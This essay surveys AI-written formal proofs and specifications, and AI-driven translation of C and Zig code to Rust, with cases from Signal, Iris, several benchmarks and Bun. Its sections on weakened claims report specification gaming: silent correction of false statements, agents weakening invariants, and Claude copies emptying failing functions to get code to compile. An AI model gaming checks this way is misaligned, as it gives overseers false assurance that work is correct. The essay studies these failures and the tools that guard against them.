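The most ambitious security theorems concern Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved properties of libsignal, the code that implements Signal's protocol. One agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and other agents then write the proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved, so an agent can't succeed by proving something easier.

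The theorems cover the exchange that starts a conversation and the method that keeps changing its keys. The properties proved include forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals today's keys from reading earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which makes a conversation private again some time after an attacker has lost access. Cryptographers have long proved such properties of protocols on paper. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect them to the unmodified code of a widely used program. The proofs apply to the program's ARM machine instructions, the kind that phones run.

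The proof has about 6.5 million lines and depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. (The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the proof's length only as "over three million" lines.) Nobody could read the whole proof, but a sceptical expert could read those 26,000 lines in a few weeks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof concerns a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages. It does not cover group chats or the rest of libsignal.

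### Concurrent programs

The no-crash theorems exclude programs with several threads because such programs are much harder to reason about. Two threads that each take ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a mistake may appear in only a few of them. For example, if two clerks book the last free operating theatre at the same moment, the program may check that the theatre is free for both clerks before it records either booking, and so book it twice.

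Iris, a large library in Rocq, lets researchers prove such programs correct. It builds on separation logic, whose main idea is to reason independently about parts of memory that do not overlap. Even with Iris, an expert may need hours or days to prove a single lemma, a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested whether AI could do this work. Their system, Aria, gives a whole lemma to Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and lets it choose its own approach. If Rocq rejects the proof, Aria passes back the step that failed and what remained to prove, and the agent can try up to 30 times. Aria also blocks the obvious ways to cheat, such as assuming the result as an axiom or deleting the lemma. It proved every lemma in four collections:

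| Collection | Lemmas |
|---|---|
| The four core modules of Iris | 4,257 |
| Safety of parts of Rust's standard library, such as the locks that threads share | 217 |
| A library about regular languages, a type of text pattern | 318 |
| Parts of Iris that nobody had yet moved to Lean | 72 |

Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the lemmas about regular languages. They followed strategies set by their designers, such as predicting one proof step at a time. Kan and colleagues conclude that a capable general agent does better without such strategies.

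The perfect score does not mean that AI could have built Iris. Experts spent more than a decade working out its definitions and dividing the theory into lemmas that each follow from earlier ones, and Aria was given the results. The original proofs are also public, so many of them may have been in the model's training data. The new proofs are still valid, but they are weaker evidence of how the agent would do on a program that nobody has verified before.

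### Whole repositories

The benchmark *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) leaves more of the organisation to the agent. It recasts 43 real software projects in Lean, 30 of them from Python and the rest from languages designed for verification. Each project has several parts that depend on one another. The agent receives a project's list of functions and its specifications, which total 2,705 across all the projects, and has to write both the code and the proofs. In a project that manages bank accounts, for instance, one specification requires every new account to have a balance of zero.

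A project counts as solved only if the agent proves all its specifications, because a bug could violate any left unproved. The average project has 63 specifications. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of proving each one, independently of the others, would solve a project of that size only about 53 per cent of the time (0.99⁶³).

The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, or 63 per cent. On the hardest projects it proved none of the specifications, so occasional slips do not explain its failures. Ten projects were not solved by any agent, even in a version of the test where agents were given working code and only had to write the proofs.

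The unsolved projects depended on facts that connect many parts of the program. In a bank's software, one such fact might be that moving money between accounts never changes the total of all balances. Every function that changes a balance has to preserve this fact, so a sensible verifier would first prove a few general lemmas about totals and then use them throughout. The agents instead tackled each specification separately. This helps explain how AI can prove all 4,257 lemmas of Iris, where people had already decided which lemmas to prove, but fail on a medium-sized project.

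Being free to write the code helped agents on the easier projects, where they replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. On harder projects, their changes to one part of the code broke proofs in another.

### Real bug reports

Most programming work is changing existing programs. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested proofs on 500 real reports of problems in open-source Python projects, from a standard benchmark that normally grades fixes by running tests.

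In one report, a plotting program cut off the top of some histograms because it calculated the picture's size from a simplified set of points. The researchers' specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. Proving everything the program relies on would be impractical, so they wrote axioms, or assumptions, about the functions that the fix uses but doesn't change. They tested these axioms on random inputs. They also confirmed that the corrected code satisfied the specification and that the original code did not.

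Claude Opus 4.8's fixes passed the hidden tests on 85 per cent of the problems. But about a quarter of the fixes that passed every test still gave a wrong result on some input, so the real success rate was probably closer to 64 per cent. When the agent had a correct formal specification to prove its fix against, the share passing the tests rose to 95.1 per cent, cutting test failures by two-thirds.

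Asking the agent to write its own specifications brought no improvement, because only 56 per cent of them passed the researchers' audit. Writing the proof is therefore no longer the main obstacle for small changes like these, which averaged two functions and 14 lines. The guarantee is weaker than the one for compiled code, because it depends on the axioms and on a translation between Python and the language of the proof.

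### How a proof can make code faster

Programmers often avoid a faster method because they can't be sure it is safe. For example, a compressor replaces each repeated passage with a reference to an earlier copy. It could run faster by copying several bytes at a time, or by skipping the check that each reference points to a valid place. A mistake in either change might corrupt one file in ten thousand, and the owner might not notice for years.

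AI agents made the compressor lean-zip faster than a Rust version. The proof checker rejected any rewrite without a proof that it recovers every file exactly, so the agents could try many aggressive changes without risking corrupted files. A proof can also establish in advance that every array position a program uses is valid, so the program can skip the checks that Rust programs normally make at run time.

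The theorem covers only correctness, so the developers still had to run the program to measure its speed. Proving correctness can even lead to slower code when the specification has no speed requirement. For example, the agents in Vero choose a simpler, slower algorithm because it is easier to verify.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing lean-zip exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The proof about the compressor had assumed that the runtime was correct. A proof about the complete compiled program would have had to cover both.

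### What a verified program costs

Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse memory. The proof is 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days. From his experience of writing proofs by hand, Sergey estimated that it would have taken five or six months without AI, so Claude made the work roughly four or five times as fast. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but some new proof strategies still needed human insight, and one part of the argument took two days.

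*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports a larger gain. Its author used Claude to prove part of a compiler correct in about 96 hours. The proof has 7,800 lines, and a comparable one had taken the author several months by hand. In this case and the earlier one, the expert already knew the subject well and did not run a controlled comparison.

For programs that need no expert, computing is the main expense. As a rough lower limit, writing the 630,000 lines of proof for cJSON once would cost about $160, if a line averages ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and a million tokens cost $25. Keles says that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the whole project. If that includes discarded drafts, Claude wrote five or six lines for every one it kept, and at that rate the cJSON proof would cost about $900. Reading files, working through error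 messages and reasoning about what to try next would add to this, perhaps several times over.

Kleppmann estimates that the seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, 391 lines would take a specialist about 11 months. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the seL4 theorem describes everything the kernel does, while the cJSON theorem rules out only crashes. But even if the computing cost about $9,000, ten times the calculated estimate, it would be far less than a specialist's pay for 11 months.

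These figures support Drexler's claim that AI makes proofs cheap, at least when the proof is of a standard property such as not crashing, which needs no new specification, or of a theory that people have already divided into lemmas. The evidence is weaker for a large new program with its own rules, since the agents failed altogether on Vero's hardest projects.

### Keeping a proof up to date

Software changes constantly, and each change can break a proof. Proofs about compiled code are especially fragile because a new compiler version may produce different instructions from the same source code. The old proof then no longer applies to the compiled program.

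For a no-crash theorem, at least, the statement stays the same from one version of the software to the next, and only the proof needs replacing. If the agents can produce a new proof for a few thousand dollars, developers could rerun the whole process before each major release, as they do with tests. That would be a great improvement on seL4, where verifying one new feature took about a person-year. Proving every version would still be too expensive for a project that changes its code 20 times a day, unless the agents could reuse most of the previous proof.

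How much of a proof can be reused after the code changes depends on how the proof is organised. If a proof about a payment function uses only the fact that another function returns a sorted list, it will still hold however programmers rewrite the sorting, as long as the list comes back sorted. If it relies on details of the old sorting code, it will fail when those details change. Ma and colleagues' axioms separate the changed code from the rest in this way. The agents in Vero were worst at this kind of organisation. No study has yet followed AI-written proofs through years of changes to a large program.

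People would also struggle to take over when the agents fail, because a 630,000-line proof is hard to repair by hand. If an urgent security patch breaks the proof and the agents need a week to restore it, a hospital using the software must leave a known flaw open for that week or install the patch without a proof.

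## Whether people can say what the software should do

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts its patients by date of birth, and someone writes the specification "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. An AI could write that program and prove it correct in seconds, and any proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

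The specification must also require the output to hold the same items as the input. This takes some care. If the rule were only that every item in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program could still drop one of two identical entries. A full specification for an input *a* and an output *b* has two parts:

- each item in *b* is no greater than the next
- every value occurs exactly as many times in *b* as in *a*

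Even this leaves open which of two patients born on the same day comes first, and how long the program may take.

AI-written specifications contain omissions of the same kind. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such specification, for a program that should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The specification fixed the length of the answer but did not require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

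Drexler's third premise is that people can state what they want precisely enough for proofs to matter. Three gaps lie between what the hospital wants and what its computer does. The proof is about a mathematical description of the program, called the "model."

| Gap between | What can go wrong with the sorting program |
|---|---|
| Intent and specification | The specification omits the requirement to keep every item |
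| Specification and model | The AI proves something weaker than the specification, such as a theorem about lists without duplicates |
| Model and running code | The model uses unlimited whole numbers, but the computer's numbers overflow |

A proof can show only that the model meets the specification, and only if the theorem is the one people agreed on. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of misstating the intention "specification risk" and leave it to the human to handle. Drexler thinks the human's share of the work is often small, and *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* estimates it separately for three cases.

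### Properties that everyone wants

For properties that everyone wants, such as not crashing and not letting intruders in, *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* puts the human burden at "approximately nil". The no-crash theorems about open-source libraries support this, since a single statement served for all of them. But Drexler's list of such properties also includes compliance with privacy laws, such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union, and the four standard database guarantees known as ACID. One of these, durability, means that a power cut cannot undo a change the database has confirmed.

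Some people prefer speed to durability. The database MongoDB has a setting that confirms a change as soon as most of its servers hold it in memory, before they have written it to disk. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) found from the project's revision history that this was a deliberate decision. A website counting its visitors might well accept the risk of losing recent changes, but a hospital recording drug doses should not.

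Privacy law is even harder to turn into a specification. HIPAA limits many uses of a patient's record to the "minimum necessary", and the GDPR has a similar rule, but neither lists the details that a billing clerk needs. Even if everyone agrees that the hospital should obey the law, someone has to decide what it requires for this clerk before there is anything to prove. Likewise, no theorem can rule out intrusion by a porter with a valid password until the specification states what porters may see. So Drexler's estimate is about right for crashes and memory errors but much too low for privacy.

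### Existing systems as a guide

When AI rebuilds an existing system, Drexler expects the burden on people to be "potentially small and informal". The new system would only have to satisfy its users about as well as a new release of familiar software does. Drexler concedes that there is no sharp line between improving old behaviour and specifying new functions.

An AI first has to find out what the old system does, and language models tend to describe the textbook version instead. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on eleven real systems, from a simple lock to databases spread over several machines. The AI reads the code and writes a model of it in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next. The benchmark then checks whether the TLA+ model is valid, whether it runs, whether it conforms to the real code, and whether it satisfies the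 system's invariants. To test conformance, the researchers run the real program, log its state before and after each step, and check that the TLA+ model allows the same step.

The team reran the benchmark with newer language models in 2026 and reported the results in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers. The models scored near 100 per cent on syntax, but averaged about 46 per cent on conformance and 41 per cent on invariants. The team had also asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Its output passed the syntax check and ran without trouble, but described very little of Etcd itself.

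Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, contained a less obvious mistake. When a server changes its vote during a leader election, ZooKeeper overwrites the old vote. The model kept both votes, a common pattern in textbooks, so it could reach states that the real system never enters.

These scores are for language models without specialised tools. The same group's agent, Specula, now gets full marks for conformance and invariants on these tasks. It runs the real system, compares the logs with its model of that system, and revises the model until they match. It also checks that the model never reaches a forbidden state, because a model that allowed every possible step would match any log. By July 2026 Specula had found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced every one by running the code. The team had reported 89 of these bugs, and developers had confirmed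 68.

Conformance tests cover only the behavior that was logged while the system ran. In one test of a lock, the program never used one of the lock's operations, so the test did not check that part of the model. A blog review, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), objects that five of the benchmark's seven distributed systems are variations on one problem, getting servers to agree. A perfect score on those systems may not predict success with other kinds of software, such as a hospital's records system.

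Even a perfect description of an old system does not settle what its replacement should do. Suppose the hospital's record system lets any doctor open any patient's file. The designers may have wanted this for emergencies, or they may never have got round to restricting it. The revision history might show which, as it did for MongoDB, but many old systems have no usable history. Whatever the designers intended, doctors who rely on open access and patients who would be alarmed by it will disagree about whether to keep it. Drexler's estimate seems fair for the parts of a system that nobody argues about, such as how it stores a date.

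### New functions and the words that describe them

For new functions, Drexler describes the work left to people as "exploring and choosing options assisted by AI". The AI then turns their choices into a formal specification. Drexler considers it impossible for people to write, or even understand, specifications of the length required, so a lot depends on how faithfully AI translates ordinary language into logic.

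*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Each agent read a problem in plain English and wrote a precondition defining valid inputs and a postcondition defining correct outputs. The researchers converted these specifications into runnable code and tried them on right and wrong answers, including inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems. The other leading models did so on 51 to 58 per cent, and often failed on problems they could write a correct program for.

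The researchers illustrate the possible mistakes with a search for the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from zero. If the specification allows any position holding 20, a verifier could certify a program that wrongly returns position 3. If the specification requires each number to be larger than the one before, the proof would succeed but would not cover lists with repeated numbers, such as this one. A specification that does not allow the answer "not found" does the least harm, because no correct program can meet it, and the failed proof draws attention to the mistake.

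Wang and colleagues collected thousands of AI-written specifications, each with code and a proof that the verifier Verus had accepted, and applied three more checks. A specification had to have some content, give the right verdict on test cases, and be provably equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3 per cent passed all three. The true share of good specifications is probably higher, because Verus can fail to prove that two equivalent specifications are equivalent, and because some of the references were faulty. The researchers screened all 762 references, picked out 61 for review and judged 36 of those to be probably defective. When they restored a missing guarantee to one reference, 10 of the 11 AI specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

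Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 mathematical statements from university textbooks into the formal language Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. Human reviewers read the 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had not, and agreed that 54 changed the meaning. Seeing Lean's error messages helped the agent produce many more well-formed translations, but the judges found nearly half of the extra ones unfaithful.

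GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, although they had only one attempt and no tools. Lean accepted 94 and 96 per cent of their translations. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of these, but a closer review by two newer models found only four real errors among them. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, and both translating models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the older agent's figures clearly understate how well current models can translate a sentence whose meaning is already exact, though a hospital's requests are seldom that exact.

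Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the difficulty can never go away entirely. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop. Their result applies to methods that must work on every text, so it doesn't rule out an AI that translates most sentences correctly, or that asks the writer what an unclear one means, as Drexler proposes.

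### Why an agent may weaken the claim

If an AI is rewarded when the checker accepts a proof, it can either prove the claim or replace it with an easier one. Suppose an agent is trying to verify a sorting program that loses duplicates. It could find and repair the bug, or it could add the precondition that the list contains no duplicates, after which the proof goes through. Both earn the same reward, but adding the precondition is less work.

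In mathematics, *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this, which the researchers call silent correction. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions, altered each one to make it false, and had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean. One of the original steps was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, which is right because 3² × 5 = 45. The altered step replaced 45 with 51. Kimina, a model trained specifically for translation into Lean, declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

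All four specialised translators made many silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct statements, made the most. General models such as Claude Opus 4.7 made far fewer. The researchers think the specialised models learned to do this in training, which rewarded them for producing statements that Lean could prove. The study covers only mathematics, but Specula's developers report similar behaviour with software. Their agents sometimes weakened invariants or adjusted a model just to make it fit the logs.

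A repair loop can have the same effect even if the model learned no bad habit in training. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean so that Lean can check them. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student had multiplied two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the faithful translation as malformed, so the system kept revising it until Lean accepted it, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake. A hospital could lose a warning in the same way if its request contained a contradiction and the AI removed the contradiction without telling anyone.

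A small change in wording can turn a strong claim into an empty one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions always have a highest point. Stated correctly, it says that there is a point at least as high as every other. If the translator swaps the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", it says that for every point there is one at least as high, which is always true because each point is as high as itself. In the hospital, "some doctor on duty can open every record" might become "for every record, some doctor on duty can open it". The second version would still hold if no single doctor could open all of one family's files and an emergency required three doctors to open them between them.

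*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) catalogues 13 kinds of unfaithful statement, all from work that the project had accepted and later had to undo. The project stopped judging quality by the number of finished proofs. It now counts a faithful statement as progress even without a proof, and requires unfaithful statements to be removed even if they have been proved.

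### What "checked in Lean" covers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the Xena Project, looked at 290 theorems that came with code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formal proofs were complete. But a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

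Buzzard therefore tests such a claim by checking whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper before he checks whether the code compiles. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

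An expert can spot that error in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. Another AI company has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

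That reasoning is much weaker for software. A famous theorem is usually close to the strongest statement that is true, so a careless change tends to make it false. A program's specification has many weaker versions that are also true. For a sorting program, one of these is "the output is in order", which is easier to prove than the full specification.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the Lean proof OpenAI published with its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not follow the argument in the written paper. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, but a hospital only needs the theorem about its program to be true and to be the right theorem.

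### Tools that narrow the gaps

The simplest defence against a weakened claim is to fix the statement before the AI starts on the proof. Lean's *Comparator* takes one file with the approved statement and another with the AI's proof. It accepts the proof only if the proof establishes exactly that statement, uses no assumptions beyond a permitted list, and passes Lean's kernel. This closes the gap between specification and model, but it works less well when the person setting the task leaves a definition for the AI to fill in. For example, an AI asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can define its answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the two equivalent. Lean's guidance is that someone or something else must always check such definitions.

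Mechanical translation, in which fixed rules turn the program into its model, closes most of the gap between model and running code. Tolmach and Klaus explain how to prove a translator correct. Its developers show that it handles each construct of the programming language correctly, then extend the result to whole programs, which are built from those constructs. This takes a lot of work, but CompCert's developers did much the same for a compiler. Translation needs existing code, so for a new design someone has to write the model first and later show that the program conforms to it. A perfect translation of a program that loses patients reproduces that fault, and neither approach addresses the gap between intent and specification.

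Tests can narrow that gap, and people can take part in them without reading any logic. Once a specification is runnable, a nurse can mark each case in a list, such as "a physiotherapist opens the record of a patient on another ward", as allowed or forbidden. If the specification gives a different answer, either it or the nurse's answer is wrong. Like all tests, these can miss mistakes in cases that nobody thought of. As Agarwal and colleagues added more varied tests, the models' measured success fell steadily. Of the specifications that passed the tests in *VerusEval*, Verus could prove only 63.2 per cent equivalent to the reference.

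AI critics can suggest cases that people miss, though the evidence on them is mixed. In *Verus-SpecGym*, an AI judge missed 26 per cent of the faulty specifications that the tests had caught. If three judges each missed 26 per cent independently, all three would miss only 0.26³, or about 2 per cent. Judges from different companies do make somewhat different mistakes. When three leading models graded agents' work in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), their errors overlapped on average by only 16 per cent on research tasks and 21 per cent on coding. But Zhang and colleagues gained almost nothing from a second judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had approved.

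Critics also become less useful as the specifications improve. Suppose a critic wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good specifications and misses 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of specifications are bad, about 79 per cent of its rejections are justified. If only 1 per cent are bad, the figure falls to about 8 per cent, and people checking the rejections spend most of their time on false alarms. This probably explains why most of GPT-5.2's rejections of newer models' translations were wrong.

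Libraries of reviewed specifications let many users rely on the same careful human reading. Mathlib is the best existing example. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives its size as over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Someone who needs a definition that is already there doesn't have to write or check a new one. A similar library for software could hold the two-part specification of sorting, the meaning of durability, and the rule that nobody can read a record without permission. Reviewed specifications can still be wrong, as the faulty references in *VerusEval* show, and a mistake in a shared definition affects everyone who uses it. But with many users, someone is more likely to notice the mistake, and correcting it once repairs every specification that depends on it. People also wrote the specifications in the Vero benchmark,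 so good results there don't show that an AI could have written them.

### When people want different things

All these tools depend on there being a single intention to capture. In the hospital, an emergency doctor wants to open any record within seconds, because an unconscious patient cannot list their medicines. A psychiatrist wants therapy notes closed to everyone outside the clinic. The billing office wants diagnoses, but some patients want it to see only a price. AI can turn each wish into an exact rule, but no program can satisfy them all.

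AI can still help a good deal. It can prove that the doctor's rule and the psychiatrist's rule contradict each other, and give a case in which they do. It can replay last year's admissions under each rule and count how often a doctor would have gone without information about a patient's medicines. It can also suggest compromises, such as letting emergency doctors open closed notes if they give a reason that a colleague reviews the next day. The psychiatrist may still refuse, believing that patients will stop talking if anyone else can read the notes. Better evidence might change that belief, but it cannot settle how much a patient's privacy is worth compared with a faster diagnosis.

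Drexler partly allows for this. Where the stakes are high, *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* calls for "deliberative processes that are formal in a human, institutional sense", such as a committee with the authority to decide. But a committee takes weeks or months to reach a decision, and faster proofs don't change that. Describing people's part of the work as exploring and choosing options fits a single client with one set of aims, but in a hospital with thousands of staff and patients, much of that work is negotiation.

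The hospital can still do the rest of the work before this disagreement is settled. It can specify a program that enforces whatever access table the committee has approved, records every exception, and lets only the committee change the table. AI can prove that the program does this for every possible table, so the committee can revise the table after each argument without anyone redoing the proof. The table might be a page or two long, in words a nurse can read.

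## Replacing insecure systems and containing the flaws that remain

Even if a hospital had a proved access program, its infusion pumps, scanners and door locks would still run older software, and an intruder who gets into one of them can often reach the rest. According to Drexler's fourth premise, better software can replace or shield what is in use before attackers gain a decisive advantage. Developing better software quickly helps only if it can be installed on the pumps. A pump's maker can patch or rewrite the old program, and either the maker or the hospital can confine it so that a flaw does little harm.

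### Patching one flaw at a time

A patch is the cheapest response to a known flaw. Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, assume that each one costs $3,000. Developers may write a patch in a day, but owners can take months to install it, and it doesn't fix the program's undiscovered flaws. Linux's developers fix about 13 publicly listed vulnerabilities a day, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). AI agents can also write patches, but their patches for complicated flaws often fail.

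The developers of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, had done more than most to catch bugs, fuzzing it around the clock and running a memory-error detector on every change. Even so, Bun's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) lists 13 bugs from a single release as a small sample, nearly all of them mistakes in handling memory. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wrote that the team could have kept fixing such bugs "one-off in perpetuity", but it rewrote the program in Rust instead.

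### What memory safety prevents

C leaves programmers to make sure that a program stays inside each block of memory it requests and frees the block exactly once. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 allowed OpenSSL to read past the end of a block. A visitor could send a server running OpenSSL a message of a few characters, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and ask for it back. The server returned the message followed by whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. Bradley and Sastry estimate that the flaw affected at least half a million servers and cost at least $500 million to clean up.

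Breaking the second rule can cause a use-after-free bug. One part of the program frees a block of memory but keeps its address, another part stores something else there, and the first part then uses the new data as if it were the old. An attacker who chooses the new data can sometimes take over the program.

Rust prevents both mistakes. Each array carries its length, and a program that reaches past the end stops instead of reading on. The compiler also gives every value exactly one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner finishes with it. Other code may borrow the value, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrower could outlast the owner. A Rust server with Heartbleed's mistake would have stopped with an error, which might interrupt the service but would not leak the keys. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) adds that these protections require that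 neither the code nor any component it uses contain the keyword `unsafe`, which lifts some of the compiler's checks. Programmers need `unsafe` to call C libraries or control hardware directly.

Memory errors cause up to 70 per cent of serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, according to estimates. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer quoted by Botmonster Tech, thinks Rust would have prevented about 80 per cent of the Linux kernel's past vulnerabilities. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, replies that Rust does not fix logic errors.

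Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has tested both opinions by adopting a Rust rewrite of its basic commands. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that an outside audit found 113 issues. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) notes that 44 of these received entries in the public list of vulnerabilities. None was a memory error, according to Botmonster Tech. Several were races, in which a command checks that a path leads to a harmless file and an attacker swaps the file before the command acts on it. Developers had had decades to fix such mistakes in the old commands. Ubuntu therefore kept the old versions of the commands that copy, move and delete files in its April 2026 release, and switched to the Rust ones in October.

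### Automating the translation

Rewriting most old programs by hand has been too expensive. Dan Wallach, a manager at DARPA, the American military research agency, told Hurley (2024) that organisations "simply can’t afford to pay enough people" to do it. His programme, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), funds tools to automate the work. DARPA's *TRACTOR* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's code. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tests the tools, still described full automation as an aspiration in its *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026).

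Intel's tool for the programme, IDEAS, goes through a C program one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that depend on nothing else. A language model translates each piece into Rust, and the compiler rejects any translation that contains `unsafe`. The tool then wraps the new piece so that the remaining C code can still call it, and runs the available tests on the combined program. When IDEAS used Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75 of 80 small test projects passed all their tests.

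Arvinte and Cornelius also tried a much larger program without giving the model any tests. They translated 112,000 lines of C from libgit2, a library for tracking versions of files, into 116,000 lines of safe Rust. The translation compiled, but several commands crashed immediately. The compiler had enforced memory safety throughout but could not check whether the program worked. In one place, the new code compared the addresses of two values instead of the values themselves. The model had also left several file operations empty, since empty functions still compile. People working with an AI assistant needed eight hours and about $6.50 of computing to get the official benchmark running and one of the crashed commands producing exactly the right output.

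Bradley and Sastry propose a Great Refactor, which would translate 100 million lines of critical open-source code into Rust before 2030. It would start with libraries that many products use and few people maintain. The budget is $98 million over five years, or about a dollar a line, and only $5 million of that pays for AI. Fifteen Rust engineers would check the translations. To read all the code, each would have to read about 6,000 lines every working day for five years, so the plan depends on automatic tests.

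The proposal estimates savings of $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit one vulnerability in 200, each incident costs $4.8 million, and 70 per cent of vulnerabilities are memory errors. These figures imply that the code contains roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities, or one in every thousand lines. That may be too many for libraries that people have fuzzed for years, but even with a tenth as many, the project would save twice what it cost. A daily.dev summary of an IEEE Spectrum article lists funding among the remaining challenges.

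Google left most of Android's old C and C++ code alone, which took less work than rewriting it, and wrote new code in Rust. Memory errors fell from about 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20 per cent in 2025. This approach suits a product with plenty of new code but does little for a finished library maintained by one volunteer.

### The largest translations so far

Companies have since translated much larger programs with AI. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) describes how GitHub moved the program that runs its coding agent to Rust. Willison (2026) quotes a developer's account of moving part of the Ladybird web browser to Rust.

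| Program | Translation | Time | Computing cost | Checks and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig to about 780,000 of Rust | 11 days | $165,000 | Passed its full test suite; 19 known regressions |
| GitHub Copilot runtime | TypeScript to over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | Existing tests ran throughout |
| libgit2 example | 112,000 lines of C to 116,000 of Rust | – | about $2,500 | No tests during translation; crashed until repaired |
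| Ladybird's JavaScript compiler | C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks | – | Output identical byte for byte; no regressions |

GitHub's port from TypeScript was meant to improve speed. TypeScript is already memory-safe, so the port removed no class of flaw, but it shows what agents can now translate.

Sumner had up to 64 copies of Claude working on Bun at a time. One copy wrote each piece and at least two others looked for faults in it. When told to make the code compile, some copies emptied the functions that had errors, so Sumner changed the instructions to forbid this. The new version passed all of Bun's tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux, before the team adopted it. Anthropic, which owns Bun, reports that the 19 regressions surfaced afterwards.

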